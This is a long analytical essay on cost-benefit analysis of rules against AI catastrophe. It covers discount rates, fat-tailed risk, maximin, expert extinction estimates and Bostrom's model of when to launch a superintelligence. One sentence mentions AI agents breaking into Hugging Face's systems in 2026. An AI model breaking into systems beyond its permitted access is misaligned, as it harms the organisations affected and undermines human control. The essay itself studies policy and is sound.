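A rule that delays AI may change g, so the analyst cannot just look up a discount rate. For projects large enough to affect economic growth, Freeman and Groom recommend estimating welfare with and without the project. Economists who model the launch of advanced AI already do this.

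The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that either explosive growth or a serious prospect of extinction would make people less willing to save, which would push up long-term interest rates. In June 2026, 30-year British government bonds yielded 2.2% after inflation, according to Freeman and Groom. This suggests that investors don't expect either outcome soon, though they may be wrong.

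### Should lateness alone count against a benefit?

Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments merely because they are later. The best-known dispute about this concerns climate change. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and growth of about 1.3%, for a rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, who built a leading climate model, used δ = 1.5% and η = 2, which gives 5.5% when growth is 2%. A benefit a century away keeps 25% of its value at Stern's rate and 0.5% at Nordhaus's.

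Stern argued that a person's date of birth is no reason to count her less. Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to match the returns people get on their savings. He could argue that if ordinary investments earn 5.5%, a government that puts money into a project earning 1.4% leaves future generations poorer than it needed to. This is a good argument if the government would invest the money for them instead, but often it would not. Market returns also show how people trade off their own consumption over time, which is weak evidence about what they owe to the unborn.

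The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that Stern's δ and η imply an implausibly high saving rate. In a simple economy where capital earns a return r, the planner should save a fraction (r − δ)/(ηr) of output, which is 97.5% with Stern's values and a return of 4%. With η = 2, the figure falls to about 49%. A reader who finds 97.5% absurd can therefore raise η and keep δ near zero.

Only about a third of the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates comes from δ, the rate of pure time preference. δ matters more for a rule that prevents deaths, because a rising value of a statistical life (VSL) cancels the growth term in the discount rate. If the value of being alive stays the same in welfare terms, a death a century from now keeps about 90% of its weight at Stern's δ, 61% at the Green Book's 0.5%, and 23% at Nordhaus's δ.

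In a 2026 submission on the British rate, the research centre CETEx recommended setting δ to zero because any higher value favours present generations over future ones. Freeman and Groom would keep 0.5%, but they admit that good estimates of society's preferences are scarce. They also want officials to publish the undiscounted costs and benefits of projects that affect several generations, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

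### Discounting for the chance that nobody survives

Even someone who rejects pure time preference can discount a future benefit because there may be nobody alive to receive it. Stern justified his 0.1% discount rate this way. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% each year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century.

The Green Book's old formula had a separate allowance, L, of 1% a year for catastrophic risk. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, L covered risks such as natural disasters unconnected with the project, along with a small premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with incomes. L was therefore not an estimate of extinction risk alone, which at 1% a year would give humanity a 37% chance of surviving a century. Freeman and Groom say that it mixed existential risk with individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified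 amounts. They would keep the 1% but treat it purely as a premium for economic risk.

HM Treasury explains that a high L is a reason to consume more in the near term, because bad shocks may be coming. Discounting for that risk makes sense for a railway, which has no benefits if nobody survives to use it. But when a rule is meant to prevent extinction, an official who thinks AI is more dangerous will, perversely, discount the rule's later benefits more heavily.

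Including extinction risk in the discount rate is also circular, because the rate then depends on the chance of extinction, which depends on whether the government adopts the rule, which may depend on the discount rate. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is 1% and a rule would permanently halve it. Humanity could expect to last another 100 years without the rule and 200 with it, so the rule adds 100 years. If the analyst also discounts those years at 1% for the risk of extinction, she counts the risk twice and gets only about 17 years. She can avoid this by leaving extinction out of the rate and multiplying each year's benefits by the chance that people survive to enjoy them, once with the rule and once without.

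Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber showed in 2008 that a catastrophe-averse planner can treat all generations alike and still discount later benefits much faster than the chance of extinction alone would justify. Such a planner especially wants to avoid an early extinction, which would prevent a great many generations from existing at once, so she is risk-averse about the total wellbeing in history. She gives more weight to benefits for the next generation because they arrive in almost every possible history, including the short ones she fears, while benefits for people a thousand years from now arrive only if history has already gone well.

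Suppose wellbeing is the same every year, the yearly chance of extinction is h, and the planner gives extra wellbeing a weight that falls by k for each year that history lasts. Her discount rate is then h + k. If h is 0.1% and k is 1%, the rate is 1.1%, and it would still be about 1% if extinction were almost impossible. So the attitude that made rule B more valuable than rule A makes ordinary benefits to later generations less valuable. The rate doesn't determine how much she should pay to prevent extinction, because it applies to benefits for people who will exist if humanity survives, not to the chance of survival.

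### Official rates in late 2026

HM Treasury changed the Green Book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026. University of York (2026) reports that the headline rate fell from 3.5% to 3%, and that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Since they did not accept everything, an analyst should check the updated guidance before using the review's 1.5% rate for an AI rule.

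The table compares the main British and American rates. The breakdown of the new British rate is the one in Freeman and Groom's review.

| Rate | Components | Value left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| UK standard rate until 28 October 2026: 3.5% | 0.5% pure time preference, 1% catastrophic risk, 2% growth | 36% |
| UK health rate under that guidance: 1.5% | 0.5% pure time preference, 1% catastrophic risk | 64% |
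| UK headline rate now: 3% | 2% risk-free, 1% risk premium | 41% |
| Recommended in the UK for "social insurance" projects: 1.5% | 2% risk-free, minus 0.5% | 64% |
| US federal programmes: 3.1% | 2% risk-free, 1.1% risk premium | 40% |
| US regulations, lower rate: 3% | Long-run return on government bonds | 41% |
| US regulations, higher rate: 7% | Average pre-tax return on private capital | 13% |

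The lower British rate for health left out the growth term because a year of healthy life does not become less valuable as people get richer. Freeman and Groom would replace it with a single rate for everything. Analysts would convert each year's health benefits into money, using a value that rises with incomes, and then discount the result. If that value rises by 2% a year, a health benefit 30 years away counts for 75% as much as the same benefit today at the new 3% rate, compared with 41% if analysts forget to include the rise.

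In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Hayden Holmes observes that people cannot save or trade health as they do money, and that many would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier later. This weakens the case for basing the discount rate for health on financial markets. In 1983, however, Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin identified a problem with discounting health at a lower rate than money. If a programme's budget earns 3% a year and health is discounted at only 1.5%, waiting another year always yields more discounted health, so the programme never begins. Their argument has little force for regulation meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, because a rule introduced after the catastrophe would not prevent any of the deaths.

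In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets discount rates. OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023) separates the risk-free rate for federal programmes from the risk premium, and lets agencies consider a different premium for programmes with different risks. OMB still listed this edition of the circular in May 2026. The newer rates OMB (2026) published in March are for leases and cost-effectiveness studies, not regulation.

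For regulations, OMB returned in 2025 to the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, under which agencies should report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. Critics object that the 7% already contains a risk premium. Investors demand high returns from businesses partly because businesses tend to fail in recessions, when investors can least afford the loss. Using British figures, Freeman and Groom put the risk-free return at about 2% and the risk premium on shares at about 5%, which also adds up to 7%. The American 7%, however, also includes taxes on business profits.

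An analyst who discounts a safety rule's benefits at 7% therefore lowers their value as if they rose and fell with the economy. If the benefits come mainly when the economy collapses, she has adjusted in the wrong direction. Preventing a loss of $10 million in 30 years is worth $1.3 million today at 7%, $5.5 million at the risk-free 2% and $6.4 million at 1.5%.

The 7% rate addresses a real concern, because if AI companies pay for the rule by cutting investments that would have earned 7%, society loses those returns. But the analyst can include that loss in the rule's costs and still discount the benefits at a lower rate. OMB's 2023 revision of A-4 suggested multiplying displaced investment by a factor of 1 to 1.2. Even a factor of 1.2 raises the rule's costs by at most a fifth, whereas raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% cuts the present value of a benefit 30 years away by about three-quarters.

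## What if the tail is fat or the probabilities are unknown?

A discount rate can shrink a large expected loss but not an infinite one. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that the usual cost-benefit methods can give an infinite expected loss for climate change. His reasoning would apply to any danger whose worst outcomes have no known limit.

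The tail of a probability distribution contains the rare, extreme outcomes. If the tail is thin, outcomes become improbable so quickly as they get worse that an analyst can ignore the most extreme ones. If it is fat, their probability falls too slowly for her to ignore them. Phillips-Robins gives share prices as an example. Between 1871 and 2021, the S&P 500 index rose by as much as 50% in one month and fell by as much as 26% in another. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the largest rise would have been about 16% and the largest fall about 15%.

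### A sum that never ends

Suppose a disaster would cut consumption to half of today's level with probability 1/2, to a quarter with probability 1/4, to an eighth with probability 1/8, and so on without end. On average, a third of today's consumption would remain.

At η = 2, the wellbeing from consumption c is −1/c. The first outcome contributes 1/2 × (−2) = −1 to expected wellbeing, the second contributes 1/4 × (−4) = −1, and every later one also contributes −1, so the expected loss is infinite. At η = 1, wellbeing is the natural logarithm of c, and the contributions are −0.35, −0.35, −0.26, −0.17 and so on. These shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, at −1.39, which is as bad as a certain fall to a quarter of today's consumption.

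Making the disaster less likely does not make the expected loss finite at η = 2. If the disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, each outcome contributes only −0.000001, but infinitely many of these contributions still add up to an infinite loss. A planner would then give up almost everything to remove the danger, even though she averages wellbeing and has no pure risk aversion.

### What the dismal theorem assumes

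Weitzman derived a fat tail from a planner's ignorance instead of assuming one. His model has two periods, today and about two centuries from now, and Y is the logarithm of the ratio of later consumption to today's. The planner knows the average of Y but has to estimate its spread from a finite number of observations. Her starting beliefs favour no particular scale, so she never entirely rules out a very large spread.

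If Y follows a bell curve but its spread is unknown, averaging over the possible spreads gives a curve with fatter tails. As Y moves further below its average, its probability then falls only as a power of the distance, while the value of an extra unit of consumption, e^(−ηY), grows exponentially. For any η above 0, the value eventually grows faster than the probability falls. More observations make the tail thinner but do not change this.

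Weitzman's infinite quantity is the expected value of an extra unit of later consumption, not the expected loss. In the small case with η = 1, an extra unit has an infinite expected value (1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + …), although the expected loss is finite. Even then, the planner would give up only about 7% of her present consumption for a store of goods that would add 1% of today's consumption to every outcome. The theorem alone therefore does not imply that society should spend everything it has on prevention.

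To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor, D, below which people die. He ties it to λ, a number like the VSL that measures how much consumption society would trade for a lower chance of its own destruction:

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1)).

With η = 2 and λ equal to 100 times yearly consumption per person, roughly the ordinary VSL, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. Raising λ to 1,000 times lowers the floor to 0.1%. Under the dismal theorem, the expected value of an extra unit of later consumption grows without limit as λ rises. Weitzman thinks the right λ for a whole civilisation is presumably far above 100, but he does not claim to know it.

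### Where to put the floor

Critics mostly attack the assumption about wellbeing. Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. If near-zero consumption is infinitely bad, society must sacrifice almost everything to avoid even a remote chance of it, and nobody behaves that way. The economist Robert Pindyck argued in a 2011 symposium that it makes little sense to place an unlimited value on extra consumption. He showed that once the analyst sets a limit, a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

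Antony Millner reviewed the dispute in 2013 and found that only the objections to the utility function held up. Because of them, society has to decide how bad a catastrophe is, especially one that changes how many people exist. He proposed a welfare function that gives such events less weight. Phillips-Robins adds that placing infinite value on survival is implausible because people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things.

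Weitzman answered that a limit replaces infinity with a large number whose size depends on where the analyst sets it. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. The small case shows when his point about the limit is convincing. Suppose the disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance, and consumption cannot fall below some floor. The table gives the share of consumption the planner would give up to remove the danger.

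| Floor, as a share of today's consumption | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 0.14% | 0.7% | 15% |
| 1/1,024 | 0.14% | 1.0% | 50% |
| About one millionth | 0.14% | 2.0% | 98% |
| No floor | 0.14% | Almost everything | Almost everything |

Someone who is risk-neutral in money would give up 0.07% of consumption. The critics are right that the extreme tail hardly matters at η = 1, but Weitzman is right at η = 3, where the choice between two arbitrary floors determines whether society should spend a seventh of its consumption or half.

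If nothing is worse than extinction, the tail of possible losses from AI ends there. Once an analyst assigns extinction a finite loss, the expected loss is also finite, because it cannot exceed that loss multiplied by the probability of disaster. She then needs to know how bad extinction is and how likely the disaster is.

### Several catastrophes at once

A society faces more than one danger, and spending to prevent one leaves less for the others. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a government therefore should not always avert every catastrophe whose prevention passes a cost-benefit test when considered alone.

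For each catastrophe, let w be the largest share of consumption that society would give up permanently to avert it, and τ the share that averting it would cost. When η is above 1, Martin and Pindyck convert both into changes in wellbeing:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1.

The government should choose the set of catastrophes with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s).

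They summarise the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". In one of their examples, η is 2 and there are three possible catastrophes, X, Y and Z. Averting X is worth half of consumption and costs a third, so B is 1 and K is 0.5. Averting either Y or Z alone is worth three-eighths of consumption and costs a fifth, so for each of them B is 0.6 and K is 0.25.

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
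| None | 1 |
| X | 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 |
| X, Y and Z | 3.2 / 2.34 = 1.37 |
| Y and Z | 2.2 / 1.56 = 1.41 |

If a government could avert only one of the three disasters, it should choose X. Averting all three would be better still, but the best option is to avert Y and Z and leave X alone. Each programme makes people poorer, so paying for the next one hurts more. Each disaster averted also makes future people richer, so averting another is worth less.

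Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven dangers, using estimates they call rough. At η = 2, the government should avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. At η = 4, it should also avert the climate catastrophe, but no longer avert bioterrorism or storms. A higher η, meaning greater risk aversion over consumption, therefore moves spending towards the worst disasters, but it can also reduce the number worth averting. When η is high enough, the best policy is to avert only one disaster.

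AI is not on their list. Suppose, using their figures, that the government has already adopted the best programmes and is considering an AI rule that would cost 1% of consumption. If the analyst measured the rule's benefit as though the other dangers were still there, that benefit would have to be roughly 1.5% of consumption at η = 2, and roughly 5% at η = 4, to justify the rule. She can avoid this problem by valuing the rule with the other programmes already in place.

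The model cannot rank the options when η is 5 or more, because the fat tail of possible losses from the climate catastrophe makes expected welfare infinitely negative. It also measures everything in consumption, so to include deaths, Martin and Pindyck treat the death of a given share of the population as at least five times as bad as losing the same share of consumption.

### Disliking risk and disliking ignorance

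All these calculations use probabilities, and for AI nobody can observe them. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that separates a dislike of risk from a dislike of unknown odds. One jar holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first jar, whichever colour wins the prize, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Risk aversion cannot explain it, because the prize is the same and red and black cannot both have less than an even chance in the second jar.

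In *The Value of a Statistical Life under Ambiguity Aversion* (2008), Nicolas Treich found that ambiguity aversion raises the VSL if money is worth more to a person alive than dead. It has the same effect as a higher starting risk of death, so it resembles the dead-anyway effect. Treich expects the increase to be modest and thinks it can hardly justify the large extra margins that environmental regulators seem to apply.

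Suppose the woman whose VSL was $10 million for tiny risks thinks her risk of dying is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. If she is neutral about ambiguity, she uses the average of 10%, and her VSL is about $11.1 million. If she is so averse to ambiguity that she gives 18% three times the weight of 2%, she acts as if the risk were 14%, and her VSL rises to $11.6 million, an increase of less than 5%.

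That calculation assumes a safety measure that lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points in either case. A rule might instead cut the risk by a tenth, however large the risk turns out to be. Its benefit would be greatest in the case she fears, and she would pay about 46% more for it than if she were neutral about ambiguity. Whether a measure cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points or by a fixed proportion can therefore matter more than the change in the VSL.

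Even the direction of the effect is not always certain. In the journal version (2010), Treich adds that ambiguity aversion may lower both the benefit and the cost of protecting oneself, so its total effect on self-protection is unclear. Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey (2018), in *The Value of a Statistical Life Under Changes in Ambiguity*, find that ambiguity aversion alone does not guarantee that a person's VSL rises when she perceives more ambiguity.

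Weitzman thinks that analysts facing open-ended disasters may not need ambiguity aversion. In his model, ignorance about the spread of outcomes already makes the tail fatter, so vaguer evidence about extreme outcomes justifies more caution. Phillips-Robins concludes nearly the opposite. If a calculation based on weak evidence implies that a policy would save billions of lives, an analyst should suspect an error and rely more on what she already knew about similar policies. In some models, the expected benefit even falls as the claimed benefit grows.

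Weitzman's planner and the sceptic differ because they start from different beliefs. The planner treats enormous effects as improbable but never negligible, whereas the sceptic assumes that their probability falls quickly towards zero as they get larger. Weitzman acknowledges that a starting belief like the sceptic's would remove the infinity. Because there is little evidence from actual catastrophes, the starting belief strongly affects the result of either calculation.

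### Planning for the worst case

A regulator who distrusts every probability could use maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Phillips-Robins tests this rule with the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious hidden defect that would harm millions. A regulator using maximin would reject the drug. Maximin also doesn't help choose among measures against a pandemic, because the worst pandemic remains possible under all of them.

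Sunstein, in his 2020 article *Maximin*, considers the rule terrible for most regulation but describes four situations in which it could be attractive:

- The worst outcome is very bad and fairly likely.
- The worst outcome is very unlikely, but so bad that its expected cost is still large.
- The distribution has a fat tail.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already recommends eliminating the danger. Maximin matters only in the other two, where Sunstein warns that eliminating the danger may be very expensive or may sacrifice an uncertain chance of enormous gains, which he calls "miracles" and sees as the mirror image of worst cases.

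The precautionary principle is less extreme. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that it is part of international law and, together with the right to life, obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI despite scientific uncertainty. Even if they are right, this duty does not determine whether a government should require a week of testing or ban large models.

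AI also makes it hard to identify the cautious choice. Everyone might die if developers proceed, but if a rule delays them, a less careful developer might take the lead, or an engineered pandemic might kill everyone before an AI system could have designed a vaccine. Maximin ranks the two policies equally if both could end in extinction, but it favours delay if the worst outcome of delay leaves a few people alive, even if the chance of an AI disaster is one in a trillion. Phillips-Robins cites the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, who think that when the odds are unknown, it would be equally rational to choose the policy with the best possible outcome. Choosing that way would favour going ahead.

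Disaster is possible with or without a delay. This is a good objection to maximin but a weak one to delay, because the two disasters need not be equally likely. A government can also end a delay if the danger turns out to be small or a pandemic begins, whereas it cannot reverse an extinction. Suppose 10 million people would die because a year's delay made cures arrive later. In a world of 8 billion people, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 800 would save as many lives on average. To judge whether a particular delay would lower the risk that much, a government has to estimate probabilities, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

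### How much do the experts' estimates change the result?

Estimates of AI risk vary widely, partly because they concern different events. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, gave a median of about 0.4%. The forecasts of AI catastrophe that Noetel cited in 2026 ranged from 2% to 12%. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%.

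An essay in Breakthrough Journal, written after AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in 2026, argues that analysts should examine the specific ways a disaster could happen instead of debating how likely doom is. It discusses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people could die. The writers disclaim any special expertise in AI, but they have a point about definitions, because an analyst who multiplies a 12% chance of catastrophe by the death of everyone combines the probability of one event with the harm of another.

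To isolate the effect of the probability, the next table treats each estimate as the chance that everyone dies and assumes that a rule removes a tenth of that chance. The last column uses the cautious risk function r(p) = p^2.5.

| Estimated risk | Deaths prevented per million people, risk-neutral | Equivalent number of certain deaths, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 400 | 990 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 4,900 |
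| 12% | 12,000 | 25,000 |
| 25% | 25,000 | 42,000 |

Going from the lowest estimate to the highest multiplies the risk-neutral benefit by more than 60. Adopting the cautious attitude multiplies it by at most 2.5, and by less when the risk is high.

Ambiguity aversion changes the result by a similar amount. Under a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, a decision maker judges each policy by the least favourable probability she considers credible. If she finds 2% and 12% equally credible, she would put the danger of inaction at 12% instead of the average of 7%, which multiplies the benefit by 1.7. If she also counted the 25% estimate as credible, the multiple would rise to 3.6, so whose estimates she finds credible could matter more than how much she dislikes ambiguity.

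Other attitudes can matter as much as the probability. In the example of a country of 100 million people, raising the number of deaths to the power 1.2 made preventing the death of everyone worth ten times as much as rule A, which prevented the same expected number of separate deaths. In the small case with a floor of 1/1,024, moving from η = 1 to η = 3 raised the planner's payment from 0.14% of consumption to 50%. A regulator who rejects the power of 1.2 on Harsanyi's grounds and assigns extinction a finite loss removes both multipliers. She still needs to estimate how much the rule would lower the risk. If it removed a hundredth of the danger instead of a tenth, every figure in the table would fall by about 90%, and she cannot work out which fraction is right from an expert's estimate of the total danger.

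## How much catastrophic risk is worth accepting for AI's benefits?

A rule that delays advanced AI may also delay cures for fatal diseases, and the people who die in the meantime are part of the rule's cost. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped make extinction from AI an academic subject, tries to measure that cost in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He leaves future generations aside and asks when launching a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would be best for people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares humanity to a heart patient who may die in a dangerous operation but will die of her disease without it.

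### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately, with a probability x of failure, gives people more expected years than never launching if

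(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. The length of the new lives matters more. If people gained only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

At a 97% risk, launching gives each person 42 expected years (3% × 1,400), two more than she has now. A risk-neutral person who cared only about her own lifespan would therefore accept the risk, although she would almost certainly die that day. Thoma's patient faced the same kind of choice at far less extreme odds.

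### What discounting and risk aversion do to the limit

To allow for risk aversion, Bostrom scores a total of x quality-adjusted years as x^(1−γ)/(1−γ). His main value for γ is 0.26, the same as that of the woman with back pain. He uses this function only in his more elaborate models, but it is easy to put into the simple choice, where the highest acceptable risk becomes

1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ).

Discounting also changes the limit. Someone with a constant yearly risk of death m and a discount rate ρ can expect 1/(m + ρ) discounted years, so at a rate of 3% a year the 40 years shrink to 18.2 and the 1,400 to 32.6. The table combines the two adjustments. Bostrom does not report these limits, but they follow from his mortality rates and his function.

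| Discount rate | γ = 0 | γ = 0.26 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 93% | 83% | 30% |
| 0.5% | 81% | 71% | 56% | 15% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 50% | 37% | 9% |
| 3% | 44% | 35% | 25% | 6% |

Bostrom's γ lowers the limit by only four percentage points, while a 3% discount rate lowers it by 53 points. Most of the 1,400 years lie centuries away, and a 3% rate gives them almost no weight. But 3% is high for pure time preference, which is what Bostrom's rate represents. Freeman and Groom would keep Britain's rate of pure time preference at 0.5%, which gives a limit of 81%. A regulator who took the 3% from an official headline rate would be including allowances for growth and economic risk in a calculation about years of life.

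At γ = 1 or more, no risk of immediate death is acceptable, because the function assigns a value of minus infinity to zero remaining years. This result depends on counting only the years that remain. Suppose a 33-year-old instead applies the same function to her whole lifespan, which would be 33 years if she died today, 73 if AI were never launched and 1,433 if the launch succeeded. She would then accept a risk of up to 79% at γ = 1 and 44% at γ = 2. As in Weitzman's model, the answer at high levels of risk aversion depends on how bad the analyst assumes the worst outcome to be.

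### Can a γ from ordinary lifespans apply to 1,400 years?

Bostrom takes his γ from studies of how people value length of life, which typically find a power between 0.65 and 0.85. He tests the corresponding γ values, 0.35 and 0.15. One way to judge such values is by the other gambles they imply. With Bostrom's main γ of 0.26, someone with 40 years left would accept a coin toss between immediate death and about 102 more years of life. With a γ of 0.5, she would want about 160 years, and with 0.9 about 41,000. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining life or die. Any γ above 0 explains that refusal, but a person who would also refuse the 102 years is more risk-averse than a γ of 0.26 implies.

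Survey respondents judge lifespans they can imagine, and the students Bleichrodt and Johannesson questioned considered at most 30 years. Their average answers imply a higher γ of 0.53, which would put the limit on acceptable risk at 81% without discounting.

A larger difficulty is that the shape of the curve over centuries can't be inferred from answers about decades. On Bostrom's curve, going from 700 years to 1,400 raises the value of a life by 67%, just as going from 20 to 40 does. Another common curve, 1 − e^(−κx), has a ceiling, so later centuries add almost nothing. If κ is chosen to give the same risk aversion as γ = 0.26 at 40 years, the highest acceptable risk without discounting is 77% instead of 93%. Two people could therefore be equally cautious about an ordinary lifespan but disagree this much about the gamble. Bostrom also tests this second curve, but he matches it to his main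 curve at the size of the discounted prize, where the two give similar results. He notes that it can imply much more caution when the prize is larger.

The extrapolation in his main model is smaller than it first appears, because a 3% discount rate removes most of the 1,400 years before γ applies. If life is twice as good after a launch, he compares about 65 discounted quality-adjusted years with 18, which people can imagine. The calculation may also count impatience twice. If a study fitted its power to undiscounted years, part of the curve may reflect a preference for having good years sooner, which the discount rate already covers.

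Some people think a life is complete at around 70. Bostrom grants that this view would justify much longer delays, but he rejects it because people may dislike the idea of extreme old age only because they associate it with illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value another year of life, but not that anyone would still value another year at age 1,000.

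### How long to wait for a safer launch

A government need not choose between launching today and never launching. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the risk by the same fraction every year, while people go on dying of other causes. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before a launch (1/40), m₁ the risk after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of failure today and s the continuous rate at which that risk falls. If the launch comes after t years, expected remaining life is

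(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−st))/m₁.

The first part is the time people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch works and by the 1,400 years it would bring. The total is highest if the launch comes when the risk of failure has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, this target is 19%, and reaching it from 50% takes 9.4 years. If it removes half the risk each year, the target is 3.4%, and reaching it takes 3.9 years. Very slow progress also strengthens the case for an early launch, because people gain little by waiting.

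The next table shows the best delay in four versions of the model when safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. Each version includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Model | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted years, risk-neutral | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
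| γ = 0.26 | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait before launch because it reduces the value placed on distant benefits. A better life after launch shortens the wait, and if the improvement is large enough, a higher discount rate can favour an earlier launch because impatient people want the better life to begin sooner. Risk aversion adds between one and two years to the wait in the last three columns.

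For the last version of the model, Bostrom also reports how much risk would remain at the best launch date under different speeds of safety progress.

| Risk removed each year | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now, at 5% | Launch now, at 20% | Launch now, at 50% | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now, at 5% | 4 days, 20% | 4.4 years, 48% | 31.7 years, 58% |
| 10% | Launch now, at 5% | 1.1 years, 18% | 8.4 years, 21% | 12.5 years, 21% |
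| 50% | 4 months, 4% | 2.3 years, 4% | 3.6 years, 4% | 4.2 years, 4% |
| 90% | 7 months, 1% | 1.2 years, 1% | 1.6 years, 1% | 1.8 years, 1% |

The speed of safety progress affects the risk remaining at launch far more than γ does. If research removed a tenth of the risk each year, a risk-neutral planner would launch once it fell to about 25%, compared with about 21% at γ = 0.26. With the same progress and a 3% discount rate, a risk-neutral planner would wait if the risk were above 34% even if the future were infinitely good, because a short wait would improve her chance of reaching it.

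These results rest on a questionable simplification, a constant 1-in-40 yearly risk of death. This gives people 40 years on average, but it also means that 2.5% of them, or about 200 million, die every year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population, because most people die towards the end of their expected span. His model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay by a factor of about three. With 0.8% in the formula and a tenth of the danger from AI removed each year, waiting a little longer is worthwhile whenever that danger is above about 6%, instead of 19%. Further delay would become more harmful later, as the people now alive grew old and more of them died each year.

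In a more detailed version of his model, Bostrom supposes that safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause after the system is ready lasts 1.3 years if the system is five years away, safety work removes 5% of the risk a year until then, and launching today would carry a 50% risk. The planner would follow a policy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which developers build the system sooner if they can and then pause, because the risk falls faster during the pause than in the years before it.

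He also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. In the same five-year scenario, with the initial risk unknown, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cut the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Requiring tests can produce this benefit only if somebody has the power to stop the launch of a system that fails them.

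Bostrom does not derive a particular policy from this analysis. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military programmes, or let computing power accumulate so that progress is explosive once the pause ends. He is less worried about a leading developer pausing to use its lead for safety work, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

### Whose lives, and whose consent?

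Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's analysis reckless. He is a mathematician who has written about extinction risk for years and counts Bostrom among his main influences. He first objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, after spending his career arguing that future generations matter. Bostrom states this restriction openly, but Haggstrom thinks that doing so lets him disown conclusions that policymakers may still act on.

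Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and answered objections there. He wrote that he would not endorse counting only existing people as the correct view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more complex view. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing the interests of everyone who might ever live. Critics replied that people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care whether humanity goes extinct.

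Even a modest concern for later generations greatly reduces the risk worth accepting. In the simplest timing model, with a 50% risk today that falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date is 9.4 years away, when the risk is 19%. If people would give up a tenth of their own expected years for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall to about 6%.

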